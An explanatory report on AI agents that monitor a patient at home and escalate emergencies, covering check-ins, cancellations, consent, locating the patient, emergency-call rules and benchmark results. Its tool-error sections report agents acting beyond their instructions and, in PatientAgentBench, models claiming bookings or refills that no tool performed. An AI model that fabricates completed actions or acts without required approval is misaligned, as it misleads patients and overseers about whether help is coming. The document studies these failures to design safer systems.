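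If the 74-year-old plays the symptoms down by saying "It's always like this", the records contradict that, because the patient's usual oxygen level at night is 90%. The agent should lower its rating only if the reply adds a fact, such as "the clip fell off and I've put it back". The chatbots in *SIM-UT* wrongly backed down when users reassured them without giving new information.

The agent's tools must be able to represent all five outcomes. The Samsung assistant that Gawade and colleagues built has a function called `get_input_from_user`, which returns the user's response as text. Its description includes no time limit and no value for silence. An invented alternative:

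```
Request:
{"tool": "check_in",
 "arguments": {"patient_id": "P-074",
               "question": "Your oxygen is low. Do you need help?",
               "devices": ["bedside_speaker", "phone"],
               "wait_seconds": 60}}

Returned result:
{"status": "no_response", "reply_text": null}
```

The other values of `status` could be "needs_help", "cancelled", "unclear" and "plays_down". Fixed code should run the countdown, so it continues even if the model stalls.

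### Whether people understand and follow good advice

The best evidence against relying on an agent that only tells the patient what to do is a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

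When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

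Information was lost in both directions between user and model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the first message left out important details in 16 of them. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but many participants left it out of their final answer.

The models also made mistakes. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

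The study ran from August to October 2024, so the models it tested are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but leave open whether people using them would do better. The participants were also calm and healthy enough to do an online task, whereas the 74-year-old is short of oxygen and has just woken up.

Unlike these chatbots, a monitoring agent already has the readings and does not depend on the patient to mention them. It should ask specific questions about anything the readings don't show, such as "Can you finish a sentence without stopping for breath?" The patient may still hear "call an ambulance" and go back to sleep, so giving advice should not count as escalation.

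Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people found difficult. Developers who test a check-in only on simulated patients may therefore overestimate how well it works.

### When a cancellation should stand

The argument from autonomy is that adults who understand their situation are entitled to refuse help, even if refusing is dangerous. Some have good reasons for refusing. *Investigating Users' Attitudes Toward Automated Smartwatch Cardiac Arrest Detection* (van den Beuken, van Schuppen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,005 smartwatch owners and 1,344 patients at risk of cardiac arrest in the Netherlands. About three-quarters of each group said they would use a watch that called an ambulance automatically.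 Among those who were unwilling or unsure, the most common reason was that they did not want resuscitation.

About a fifth of those patients had severe lung disease. Someone with advanced COPD may have decided, after talking to a doctor, not to go to hospital again. Checking first also has a practical benefit, since patients who can't stop an unwanted call may stop wearing the device and lose its protection.

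The opposing argument is that the emergency may have impaired the patient's judgment when they cancelled. A tap on "I'm OK" doesn't show that the patient understood the question, or even that the patient was the one who tapped. Accepting a single tap is reasonable on a consumer watch, where false alarms greatly outnumber emergencies, but it is harder to justify when the agent estimates a 60% chance of an emergency.

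The 74-year-old patient's cancellation should stand if they give a clear answer that fits the readings, if their oxygen returns to its usual level, or if their care plan records a refusal that covers this situation. The agent should question the cancellation if the patient's oxygen stays low, if their words contradict the tap to cancel, or if someone else may have cancelled.

The agent can question a cancellation without sending an ambulance against the patient's wishes. It could stop the emergency call but ask a nurse to phone the patient, who would lose a few minutes of sleep. The nurse can find out whether the patient understands the risk and still refuses. The cancellation should cover only the event that prompted the emergency call. If the patient's oxygen saturation later falls from 84% to 78%, the agent should ask again.

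The Samsung assistant has a much simpler rule. When the user triggers "End SOS", it texts the ambulance that the emergency "has been resolved" and tells the emergency contacts that no further help is required. In the synthetic example, it doesn't check the user's vital signs or ask a question first, so its only evidence is that someone ended the alarm. Apple and Google are more careful once a watch has called emergency services. If the call was accidental, both advise users to stay on the line and explain the mistake to the operator, who can then judge whether the caller sounds well.

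### Alarms from users and alarms from sensors

Gawade and colleagues describe two kinds of alarm. The user triggers a "Hard SOS", "where we are sure of an emergency situation", while abnormal readings trigger a "Soft SOS". The assistant contacts someone other than the user only for a Hard SOS.

When a user presses an SOS button, the agent should usually call for help without asking questions, because the user almost certainly wants help and questions would waste time. The agent can't be sure, though, since people sometimes press buttons by accident. Holding the side button on an Apple Watch starts a warning sound and a countdown, which gives the wearer time to let go before the watch calls for help. The watch also has an on-screen slider that calls without a countdown, for people who need to avoid making noise.

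The second half works badly for patients who can't press a button, because an alarm from the sensors may be the only one. Gawade and colleagues also say the software texts friends and ambulance services "based on the severity of the detected abnormality," but their worked example of a Soft SOS doesn't include this step.

A better design would let an alarm inferred from sensor data become as serious as one raised by pressing a button. When the sensors suggested an emergency, the agent would ask the patient about it, and would escalate if the patient confirmed it, gave a confused answer or stayed silent through a loud alarm.

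Inferred alarms cause false calls, and the emergencies they miss are hard to count. Van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues (2026) write in *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch* that developers have built cardiac arrest detectors for watches largely on simulated or artificially induced events. Google likewise tested its breathing feature on volunteers who simulated emergencies in a laboratory. Tests on supervised volunteers lying still provide little evidence about how a frightened patient would respond to a countdown.

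### Consent given in advance

A patient who is confused at 02:15 can't make a considered decision about who should know. The service therefore has to ask when the patient enrols, and the answer should be specific to each recipient. For the 74-year-old, the agreement might be:

| Recipient | When | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Night staff | Any urgent alert | Readings, medication, care plan and the patient's replies |
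| Daughter | Likely emergency, or no reply | That the oxygen alarm went off, whether the patient answered, and who else knows |
| Neighbour with a key | No reply | A request to knock and go in, without health details |
| Emergency call centre | Likely emergency | Address, how to get in, the reading, COPD and any recorded refusal of treatment |

The patient should also decide in advance what happens if they cancel a call for help at night. If they agree during the day that a nurse may phone after a cancellation, that resolves much of the conflict between respecting their autonomy and allowing for impaired judgment.

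Apple's fall feature already sends different information to emergency services and emergency contacts. Emergency services get the wearer's coordinates. They also get the Medical ID, a health summary the wearer fills in, but only if the wearer has turned on a sharing setting and is in one of four countries. Emergency contacts get the wearer's location and a message that the watch detected a fall and called for help. Apple turns the feature on automatically for users aged 55 and over who have entered their age, so the 74-year-old might have it without choosing it. Google's two features require the user to opt in.

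Withdrawing consent should stop future sharing, but it may not remove data the company already has. Google stores heart rate and movement data when its watch detects a loss of pulse. Turning the feature off does not automatically delete these records, and Google tells users who want them deleted to delete their whole Google account. A monitoring service should let patients remove one contact without leaving the service, and tell them separately what happens to old records. If the 74-year-old removes the daughter during an alarm, that raises the same doubts as a cancellation, so the night staff should know about it.

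### Trusted contacts in chatbots

Consumer chatbots have begun to contact other people too, though for a different kind of emergency. In May 2026, OpenAI began offering adult ChatGPT users the option of naming one trusted contact, whom it may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe the process:

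1. The user invites an adult, who must accept within a week.
2. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Trained reviewers read the conversation. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message asking them to check in. It gives the general reason but no chat details.

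Health agents could copy several parts of OpenAI's arrangement. The contact has agreed to the role, the user knows a message may follow, and the message reveals little. Either side can end the arrangement at any time, and OpenAI tells the contact if the user removes them. This keeps a relative from believing they are still on call, but it might discourage someone from removing a relative they are afraid of.

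The rest of OpenAI's feature would not suit the 74-year-old. An hour is far too long to wait when oxygen is falling, and one contact is not enough if that person is asleep. OpenAI warns that the feature is not an emergency service and that the contact may not always be available. It also doesn't describe any step where the contact confirms that they have taken on the case.

A feature that people must set up in advance protects only those who find it. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that setting up the feature could be challenging for someone in crisis. A monitoring service can avoid this problem by choosing emergency contacts with the patient on the day it delivers the oximeter.

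Other companies have focused on teenagers. Mangalam (2026), in *Meta AI will bring parents into the loop when teens mention self-harm*, reported in July that Meta was adding alerts to parents and human review of sensitive conversations. Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, reported that Google's Gemini could not report chats to parents in early November, but that Google appeared to be building this feature.

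## Finding the person and reaching emergency services

When someone dials an emergency number from the patient's bedside, the phone network usually connects them to the emergency call centre for that area, and they can tell the dispatcher, who takes the call and sends a crew, which door to knock on. An agent running on a server has neither advantage, so if the 74-year-old doesn't respond to the alarm, it has to find the right call centre and provide an address where a crew can get in.

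### What a crew needs to find someone

US rules require many phone services to send a "dispatchable location" with every 911 call. The FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, adopted the rules in *Implementing Kari's Law and Section 506 of RAY BAUM'S Act* (2019). According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, a dispatchable location is a validated street address plus any apartment or suite number needed to find the caller. Bandwidth, a telephone provider, explains the reason in its guide to the rules: a responder with only the main street address is unlikely to find someone in a fourth-floor conference room quickly. A patient on the fourth floor of an apartment block is just as hard to find at night, and may not be able to open the street door.

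Mobile networks can send coordinates instead, according to *FCC Implements New Processes for Collecting Broadband Deployment Data; Overhauls Form 477*, a summary by the Cloud Communications Alliance, an industry group. Coordinates work well for finding a car on a motorway but less well for finding a flat. If a phone's position is accurate to within 40 metres, the patient could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square metres, which might include several buildings.

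### Three ways to place the call

| | Patient's own mobile phone | Internet phone service | Monitoring company in another city |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines which call centre answers | The phone's position or the mast it is using | The registered address, unless the service can locate the caller automatically | The number that the company dials |
| Location the dispatcher receives | Coordinates or an address | The registered address or an automatic location | Whatever the caller tells them |
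| Typical error | The phone is not with the patient | The address is out of date | The company dials the wrong centre or has an old record |

The patient's own phone is usually the best one to call from because it can send its location automatically. Many European countries use Advanced Mobile Location (AML) for this. When someone dials the emergency number, the phone turns on its location services, works out its position from satellites, Wi-Fi networks and phone masts, and sends the result to the emergency services, often in a text message that the caller doesn't see. Android phones do this through Emergency Location Service, and iPhones support AML too. The call centre needs equipment that can receive the data.

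But AML starts only when that phone makes an emergency call, so an agent that calls from a server doesn't trigger it. Android also normally prevents ordinary apps from calling emergency numbers automatically. An app can open the dialler with the number filled in, but somebody has to press the call button. Google and Apple can build automatic calling into their own watches, but an independent developer may be unable to place automatic calls from the phone, which is the best route for a patient who doesn't respond.

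An agent that speaks on the phone will therefore probably use an internet phone service. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Enhanced 911 services now mandatory* (2005) describes the original US rules, under which the provider sends the call to the centre that serves the caller's "Registered Location", along with that address and a call-back number. If the address is out of date, the call goes to the wrong centre, and the mistake is hard to notice because the dispatcher sees an address in their own area. The FCC amended these rules in 2019 so that services could supply the location automatically.

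Automatic location doesn't help much when a server places the call. A monitoring service might have 500 patients but only one phone account, registered to its office. Unless it sends the patient's address with each emergency call, a call about the 74-year-old would go to the centre nearest the office. The FCC also requires internet phone providers to warn users about the limits of emergency calling with stickers or labels. When the customer is a monitoring company, the patient may never see the warning.

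If a nurse at a monitoring company in another city dials 911, the call goes to a centre near the nurse, which may be able to transfer it to the patient's area, but this takes time. The company should therefore store a direct number for the call centre that covers each patient's home, and check it regularly. A call to a direct number doesn't transmit the patient's location, so the nurse or the agent has to read out the address.

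### How help ends up in the wrong place

Even after the agent reaches a call centre, it can send the crew to the wrong door. Here are three ways this could happen to the 74-year-old:

| Error | Where help goes | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The phone last reported its position at 16:40, when the patient was visiting a friend | The friend's house | Comparing the time of the position with the time of the alert |
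| The record contains the street address but no flat number | The right building, which the crew then has to search | Requiring a flat number at enrolment, or confirmation that there isn't one |
| The patient has taken the oximeter to a holiday cottage | The patient's empty home | Checking where the oximeter is connected, and asking "Are you at home?" during the check-in |

An agent can detect these errors more easily if the location tool returns every available location with its source and time. An invented result, assuming that the patient has agreed to share this data:

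```
{"patient_id": "P-074",
 "locations": [
   {"source": "address_on_file",
    "address": "14 Mill Lane, Flat 3B",
    "confirmed_days_ago": 33},
   {"source": "phone",
    "place": "6 km from home",
    "accuracy_metres": 40,
    "time": "16:40"},
   {"source": "oximeter_hub",
    "place": "matches address_on_file",
    "time": "02:15"}]}
```

The phone's position is nearly ten hours old. The hub that relays the oximeter readings was connected from the home address at 02:15, so the patient is probably there. An agent that always preferred satellite coordinates to a written address would send the ambulance 6 km away from the home.

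If two recent locations conflict, the agent should give the dispatcher both and say which is more likely. For example, if the person is probably at their cottage but may be at home, the crew could go to the cottage while a neighbour checks the home.

### Emergency calls that carry only data

A voice call is an awkward way for one computer to pass readings and an address to another. Rosen, Schulzrinne and colleagues (2020), in *Non-interactive Emergency Calls*, set out an internet standard, RFC 8876, for emergency calls with no conversation at all. They give sensors and certain medical monitors as examples of devices that could use it. The device sends an alert in a standard format, along with its location, in one of two ways:

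- It can send the alert to an intermediary, such as a monitoring company, which decides what to do next. The intermediary can forward the data to a call centre or set up a voice call.
- It can send the alert straight to the emergency services' network. A routing server then uses the location to find the right call centre, so the sender doesn't need to know which one to contact.

The second option would solve the problem of calling from another city, but it would not correct a wrong address. An alert that gave the 74-year-old's previous address would go to the wrong call centre.

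The receiving system should reject an alert with code 425 only if the alert contains nothing responders could use. Otherwise, it can accept the message with code 200 ("OK") but attach an error, such as "Not enough information to determine the purpose of the alert". An agent that checks only for code 200 will miss the error and record a success. Even a 200 reply without an error doesn't identify who, if anyone, has taken on the case.

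Rosen and colleagues do not define a way for the call centre to call back, since the devices sending these alerts usually can't receive calls. But the alert can include contact details, so a monitoring service could add the night nurse's phone number. A server that doesn't support these alerts returns an error, and the agent or a nurse would still have to phone the call centre.

### What US law says about artificial voices

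US federal rules generally prohibit calling emergency lines with an artificial or prerecorded voice, but they exempt calls "made for emergency purposes" and calls the recipient has agreed to in advance. The eCFR's *Delivery restrictions* lists the lines covered, which include 911 and the emergency lines of hospitals, doctors' offices, poison control centres, fire services and police. The same restriction and exemptions apply to mobile numbers, which most relatives will have.

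The FCC (2024) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. It announced in a press release that it had made such voices in robocalls illegal, but *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a legal analysis, notes that these calls are still legal, with restrictions. The restrictions apply even if a live person controls the voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC confirms TCPA artificial or prerecorded voice restrictions apply to AI technologies* (2024). A nurse who types replies for a synthetic voice to read out therefore needs the exemption as much as an agent does.

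The rules define emergency purposes broadly, as calls made necessary by any situation affecting consumers' health and safety. A call about the 74-year-old's falling oxygen should qualify, even if the cause turns out to be a loose clip. A developer who calls 911 to test a new agent would have a much weaker case. The FCC also bars automatic dialling equipment from contacting call-centre numbers on a special do-not-call registry, except for an emergency purpose. Monitoring companies may need to dial those direct numbers. States and cities may add their own rules to these federal ones.

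The exemption covers the emergency call to a relative but perhaps not a routine message the next morning. A monitoring service should get the relative's consent to both when they agree to be a contact. If they later reply "stop" to a routine text, the service must stop sending messages that require consent. Emergency calls don't require consent, but software that blocks all outgoing calls and texts to numbers that have replied "stop" could block them too.

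### Why an honest agent can sound like a hoax

Call centres already receive calls with AI-generated voices, but the best-documented ones are hoaxes. In swatting, someone reports an invented shooting or bomb to send armed police to a victim's address. Diaz (2026), in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers*, reported in November that swatters increasingly use synthetic voices and sound effects. The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) describes a survey with 766 responses from people in emergency communications, mostly about 2025, that recorded 262 reports of AI-generated voices in hoax calls. Staff noticed a robotic tone, flat rhythm or odd phrasing. The count leaves out any voices that fooled them, and the survey doesn't show what share of all emergency calls used AI.

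The FBI lists signs of a hoax call, and a monitoring agent could easily show several of them:

- It calls from an internet phone number.
- It uses a call centre's non-emergency number.
- It is the only caller to report the incident.
- It can't answer detailed questions.
- It mispronounces a street name.
- It sounds calm, or as if it is reading a script.

The FBI advises people to consider these signs together and in context. Call takers also have to treat each report as genuine until they have proof that it is a hoax, according to the Public Safety Threat Alliance. Suspicion is therefore probably more likely to delay an ambulance than to stop it, but a delay of a few minutes could matter to the 74-year-old.

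Even call takers who believe the agent may not know how to handle its call. In Route Fifty's *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls* (2025), an official at the National Emergency Number Association warned that operators may lack the knowledge or procedures to handle automated calls from smart devices. A monitoring service can reduce this risk by introducing itself to local call centres before it enrols patients in their areas. The agent should say in its first sentence that it is automated, and it should offer a number where a human will answer. Someone should also check in advance that the synthetic voice pronounces the patient's street correctly.

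The agent's call may not reach a person. New Orleans uses AI to answer some 911 calls when dispatchers are busy, but only calls from within 200 metres of a car crash that someone has already reported, according to Northeastern University's *911 gets an AI assist*. If someone had reported a crash that close to the 74-year-old's home, AI might answer the agent's call. An agent should therefore be tested on calls answered by automated systems as well as by people.

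### What the dispatcher needs to know

The usual order of an emergency call is to establish the location, the patient's identity and the problem, assess the scene, send a crew, update the crew, give instructions to the caller, and close the call. The dispatcher will therefore want to know:

- the exact address, how to get in, and a number to call back
- what has happened and when it started
- whether the patient is awake and breathing
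- the patient's age and any relevant illness or treatment
- whether anyone is with the patient
- whether anything at the address could endanger the crew.

A monitoring agent can describe the patient's illness and recent readings better than most callers, but it may have no information about whether the patient is conscious. Language models can fill such gaps with plausible answers. If the agent replied "Yes, breathing normally" without evidence, the dispatcher might send a slower response.

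When the agent can't answer a dispatcher's question, it should say "I don't know" and give the most relevant fact it has, with the time it was recorded. For example, if the dispatcher asks whether the patient is breathing, the agent could report 26 breaths a minute at 02:15 and add that nobody has seen the patient. The monitoring service could also restrict the agent to a sheet of facts that fixed code assembles from the record and the sensors. If the dispatcher asks for something that isn't on the sheet, the agent offers to connect a nurse.

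Following the dispatcher's instructions is harder still, because an agent can't open an airway or unlock a door. It should tell the dispatcher immediately that it isn't in the room. It could then play the instructions through the bedside speaker or add the neighbour to the call.

### A simulated emergency call centre

*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models handle the conversation between an emergency caller and a dispatcher, with a model playing each side. The caller model received a scenario based on hospital records and played one of six roles, such as the patient, a relative or a bystander. The dispatcher model sorted the problem into one of 32 categories, updated its choice after every turn, and retrieved the relevant instructions. It could also use tool calls to contact other services, such as police or fire crews.

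Four physicians rated 100 simulated calls, with all four rating 20 of them:

| What the physicians judged | Result |
|---|---|
| The dispatcher contacted the right other services | 94% |
| It told the caller to call back if necessary | 97% |
| It gave advice where advice was needed | 91% |
| The number of questions was merely acceptable (3 out of 5) | 37% |

The 94% figure is uncertain because the physicians differed significantly in how often they judged that the dispatcher had contacted the right services. Another language model produced the services' replies, so the result shows that the dispatcher usually chose a suitable service but not that a real one would have responded. Li and colleagues also found calls where the dispatcher asked too many questions or settled on the wrong type of problem too early.

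The simulation provides even less evidence about agents that call for help, because it tested the model as the dispatcher. The caller was meant to sound like a worried person, and none of the six roles was a remote monitoring service. No human dispatcher took part, and the reported response times of about two seconds were calculated from the number of utterances rather than measured.

In a more relevant test, professional dispatchers at a training centre would take calls from a monitoring agent. For some calls, the agent's fact sheet could have an old address or lack a flat number. Researchers could measure how long the dispatcher took to get a correct address, how often the agent invented an answer, and whether the dispatcher would have sent a crew. They could repeat the calls with a nurse reading from the same fact sheet to see how much the artificial voice itself matters.

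### Contacting relatives and neighbours

A list of emergency contacts often starts with the closest relative, who may not be the most useful person at 02:15. For the 74-year-old, the neighbour with a key should come before a daughter who lives an hour away, because the neighbour can open the door within minutes. The agent should phone both while the ambulance is on its way, without waiting for either to answer. If each of three contacts had a 40% chance of answering at that hour, independently of the others, nobody would answer 22% of the time. (The 40% is invented.)

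The agent may mistake the daughter's voicemail greeting for the daughter herself, deliver its message and record that it has told her. Some phones also use software to screen unknown callers, so a voice that asks who is calling may not belong to a person. The agent can ask the recipient to press a key, such as 1 for "I can go now" and 2 for "I can't go", which a recorded greeting won't do. If the agent reaches voicemail, it should leave a short message with a call-back number and try the next person.

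Many phones silence calls at night. When the service enrols the patient, it can ask each contact to save the service's number and allow its calls at any hour. A test call one evening would show whether this works.

Some relatives will answer but be unable to get to the patient, perhaps because they are abroad, can't drive, or are too frail to climb the stairs. The agent should ask each of them whether they can reach the patient within ten minutes, and keep looking if the answer is no. A relative who can't come may still know that the patient is away for the weekend, or where to find a spare key.

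A relative in another city may also dial 911, which would connect them to their own local call centre. The agent should tell the relative whether somebody has already called an ambulance, and give them the direct number for the centre that covers the patient's home. Otherwise, two call centres might spend time on the same patient.

### The call about the 74-year-old

By 02:17, the patient has not responded to the alarm or a phone call, and the agent phones the emergency call centre. Its opening message starts with the address in case the line drops:

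```
This is an automated call about a possible medical
emergency at 14 Mill Lane, Flat 3B, on the third floor.

The patient is 74, lives alone and has COPD, a lung disease. A home sensor has shown blood oxygen of 85 percent or less since 02:10. The patient's reading is usually about 90 percent at night.

The patient has not answered an alarm or a phone call.
Nobody has seen them. Please send an ambulance.
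A nurse at our service can speak to you now.
```

The agent's fact sheet should separate what it knows from what it has inferred and what nobody knows. Some details here, such as the neighbour's flat, are new inventions:

| If the dispatcher asks about | The agent answers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the patient is at home | "Probably. The sensor is connected at this address." | Inferred |
| Consciousness | "I don't know. We have had no reply since 02:15." | Unknown |
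| Breathing | "A sensor measured 26 breaths a minute at 02:15. The usual rate is 18." | Known, but two minutes old |
| A faulty sensor | "I can't rule it out. Oxygen has been falling since 00:40, and breathing is faster than usual." | Unknown, with evidence against it |
| Chest pain or confusion | "I don't know. Nobody has been able to ask." | Unknown |
| Oxygen treatment at home | "The record doesn't list any. I don't know if that is up to date." | Known only from the record |
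| Refusal of treatment | "The care plan doesn't record one." | Known only from the record |
| Getting in | "The neighbour in Flat 3A has a key, but hasn't answered the phone yet." | Key known, access unknown |
| Dangers to the crew | "I have no information about that." | Unknown |
| Helping the patient | "I'm not in the room. I can play your instructions through a speaker by the bed." | Known |

The agent should stay on the line and report new readings as they arrive. If the patient wakes up and says "I'm fine", the agent should relay those words and the latest oxygen reading to the dispatcher, and let the dispatcher decide about the ambulance.

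## Errors in multi-step tool calls

The agent's call to the dispatcher depends on earlier tool calls to read the right patient's record, try to wake the patient, look up the address and find the local call centre's number. An error in any of these could send help to the wrong address or prevent it from being sent, even if the agent answers all the dispatcher's questions well.

### Nine kinds of error

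| Error | Example for the 74-year-old | What the log of tool calls shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent sends a secure message to the patient's doctor, who will read it in the morning, instead of phoning the night staff | A successful call to the wrong function |
| Wrong argument | It gives the call centre "Flat 3A" instead of "Flat 3B" | A successful call with a wrong value |
| Wrong order | It phones the call centre before looking up the address | The address lookup comes after the phone call |
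| Skipped step | It finds the neighbour's number but never phones | A lookup with no phone call after it |
| Result not checked | The text to the daughter comes back as undelivered, and the agent carries on as if she knew | A failure message, then no change of plan |
| Stale result reused | At 02:40 it tells the dispatcher that the patient's oxygen "is 84%", from a reading taken at 02:15 | No request for a newer reading |
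| Action repeated | The connection times out after the call centre has answered, so the agent phones again and reports a second emergency | A timeout, then the same call again |
| Action taken without confirmation | It calls an ambulance although the service requires a nurse's approval first | No approval before the call |
| Fabricated completion | It tells the patient "Your daughter is on her way" without having contacted her | No call that matches the claim |

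In seven of the nine rows, the log may contain no error messages, so software that only watches for error messages would miss most of these failures.

Some of the rows describe similar errors. For example, the Samsung assistant's premature announcement of an ambulance belongs under "result not checked", not "fabricated completion". The order of steps matters only when one step needs another's result or permission.

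Agents also take actions that nobody requested. In one example from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), eleven models had to reply to a client's complaint by email, and four of them also added a comment to a linked support ticket. A test that checked only for the reply would have passed all four. Similarly, a test that checked only whether a health agent alerted the night staff as instructed would pass an agent that also texted a relative whom the patient had removed from the contact list.

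### PatientAgentBench

*PatientAgentBench*, published by Amazon researchers in July 2026, tested ten models as agents that talk to patients and act for them. The agents had 15 tools: five for appointments, three for prescriptions, two for telehealth and five for the patient's profile. The tools changed a simulated clinic's records, so an appointment slot was no longer free after an agent booked it.

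Another language model played the patient in 1,200 invented scenarios. Each of the ten models tested went through every scenario, for a total of 12,000 conversations of up to 15 turns. The agent could read the patient's record but had to ask the patient why they had got in touch.

A jury of two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. The jury could read the log of tool calls, so it could tell a real booking from an invented one. An average of 3 or more counted as a pass. The table shows the three dimensions that separated the models most:

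| Model | Triage passes | Workflow passes | Clinical safety passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 98% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86% | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 89% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 95% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 73% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32% | 72% | 79% |
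| Qwen3-Next-80B | 32% | 58% | 56% |

Even the weak models reliably escalated obvious emergencies, so a triage pass rate of 32% does not mean that a model missed 68% of emergencies. The weak models lost marks mainly for acting before asking enough clinical questions, for example by processing a refill for a patient on several medicines without asking about symptoms. Some models also assessed each symptom separately and missed what several mild ones meant together. The weakest models sometimes dropped a correct escalation when the patient objected, as the chatbots in *SIM-UT* did.

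Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on workflow in 95% of conversations but on triage in only 36%, so an agent can operate its tools well but use them at the wrong time. Triage scores were also lower when the simulated patient was terse, stoic or sceptical, traits a 74-year-old might show by saying "It's always like this."

The workflow errors match several rows of the classification:

- **No confirmation.** The weaker agents often acted before the patient had agreed. One simulated patient replied, "Wait, did you actually send that?"
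- **Wrong tool or argument.** Agents put patients who had asked for a phone visit into a video queue. Others accepted the nearest free appointment without checking it against the time the patient wanted.
- **Result not checked.** This happened even with strong models. Some agents running on Claude models repeatedly told a patient that an appointment was on 2 July when the tool had returned 3 July.
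- **Fabricated completion.** Qwen3-Next-80B frequently reported appointments as booked or refills as submitted when no tool had run. It tended either to complete a workflow correctly or to invent the whole thing.

GPT-OSS-120B passed on workflow in only 73% of conversations, but it rarely reported actions as complete when they weren't, and offered workarounds instead. An agent can therefore perform poorly on workflow and still report accurately what it has done.

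The strongest models failed on safety or workflow in only 1% to 3% of conversations. Apart from unchecked results, their main failure was leaving out a crisis line number after recognising that a patient was suicidal. The Amazon researchers recommend building crisis information into the software instead of relying on the model to include it.

Two of the models also received extra clinical guidance suited to each patient's risk. This raised Claude Opus 4.8's average triage score from 3.70 to 4.36, but its workflow score fell from 4.41 to 4.32. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 0.52 points on triage and nothing on workflow. Better clinical instructions evidently don't make an agent read its tools' output more carefully.

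### How far the scores can be trusted

Eight clinicians rated a sample of 75 conversations. The jury's score was within one point of the clinicians' average 84% of the time on both triage and workflow, and 79% to 93% of the time across all six dimensions. The clinicians agreed with one another about as well or less well. But one point is a wide margin on a five-point scale with a pass mark of 3.

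The jury was stricter than the clinicians by an average of 0.52 points on triage and 0.67 on workflow, so clinicians might have passed more of the conversations. However, a conversation received a 4 by default on any dimension where it offered little to judge, which would tend to raise the pass rate. Both jury models were also among the ten models tested, and they ranked first and second overall. The clinicians' check makes it unlikely that the jury models' bias towards their own conversations explains the large gaps in the table, but it can't rule this out for the small gaps at the top.

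The greater limitation for the 02:10 case is the set of tools in *PatientAgentBench*. None of the 15 tools can look up the patient's location or call an emergency number. The closest options are sending a secure message to the patient's doctor and joining a queue for a video visit. In an emergency, the agent could only tell the patient to call for help, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence on locating the patient, contacting an ambulance or confirming that someone has taken over.

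The same kinds of error would probably occur in those steps, but at different rates. A booking tool returns a date that the agent can compare with the request, while a phone call may reach a voicemail greeting. The simulated patients could also object when the agent did something unexpected, but an unresponsive patient won't correct a wrong address.

### Small error rates add up

Once fixed code has raised the alert, six of the seven steps remain. Suppose that each succeeds 98% of the time and that the errors are independent:

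```
0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98  =  0.886
```

All six steps succeed in 88.6% of cases, so at least one fails in about one emergency in nine. Most steps also involve several tool calls. Sentinel averaged 14 tool calls for each reading it rated as an emergency, without contacting anyone.

| Success rate of each step or call | All 6 succeed | All 14 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73.5% | 48.8% |
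| 98% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 86.9% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 98.6% |

To get all six steps right 98% of the time, each would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

The calculation treats every error as if it made the whole escalation fail, which overstates the failure rate. An agent that fails to fetch the medication list can still get an ambulance to the patient. The calculation also assumes that a step works equally well regardless of the output of earlier steps, which is rarely true. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, mapped 262 papers on validating agents and argue that failures often arise from how the parts work together. If so, a developer can't find the overall success rate by measuring each step separately and multiplying the results.

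### Why failures come together

Real failures often share a cause. If one lost network connection caused every failure in the calculation above, all six steps would succeed or fail together, and the chain would work 98% of the time instead of 88.6%.

Backup contacts help much less when a single fault can block all of them. Suppose the agent tries the call centre, the neighbour and the daughter, and technical faults block each call 2% of the time. If the faults are independent, all three calls fail about 8 times in a million. If the faults all come from the same phone service, all three calls fail 2% of the time, which is 2,500 times as often. A wrong address in the record has a similar effect, because the agent gives it to everyone it contacts.

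*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) provides the best evidence on how one error spreads. It compared pairs of runs on the same simulated task. In one run of each pair, after the model wrote its first tool call, software replaced one important value with a plausible wrong one, such as Manchester for London or another patient's identifier. The agent could notice the mistake only from the call's result. Over 1,085 pairs, the replacement raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. In pairs where the altered call ran without an error, the share rose by 44.7 percentage points.

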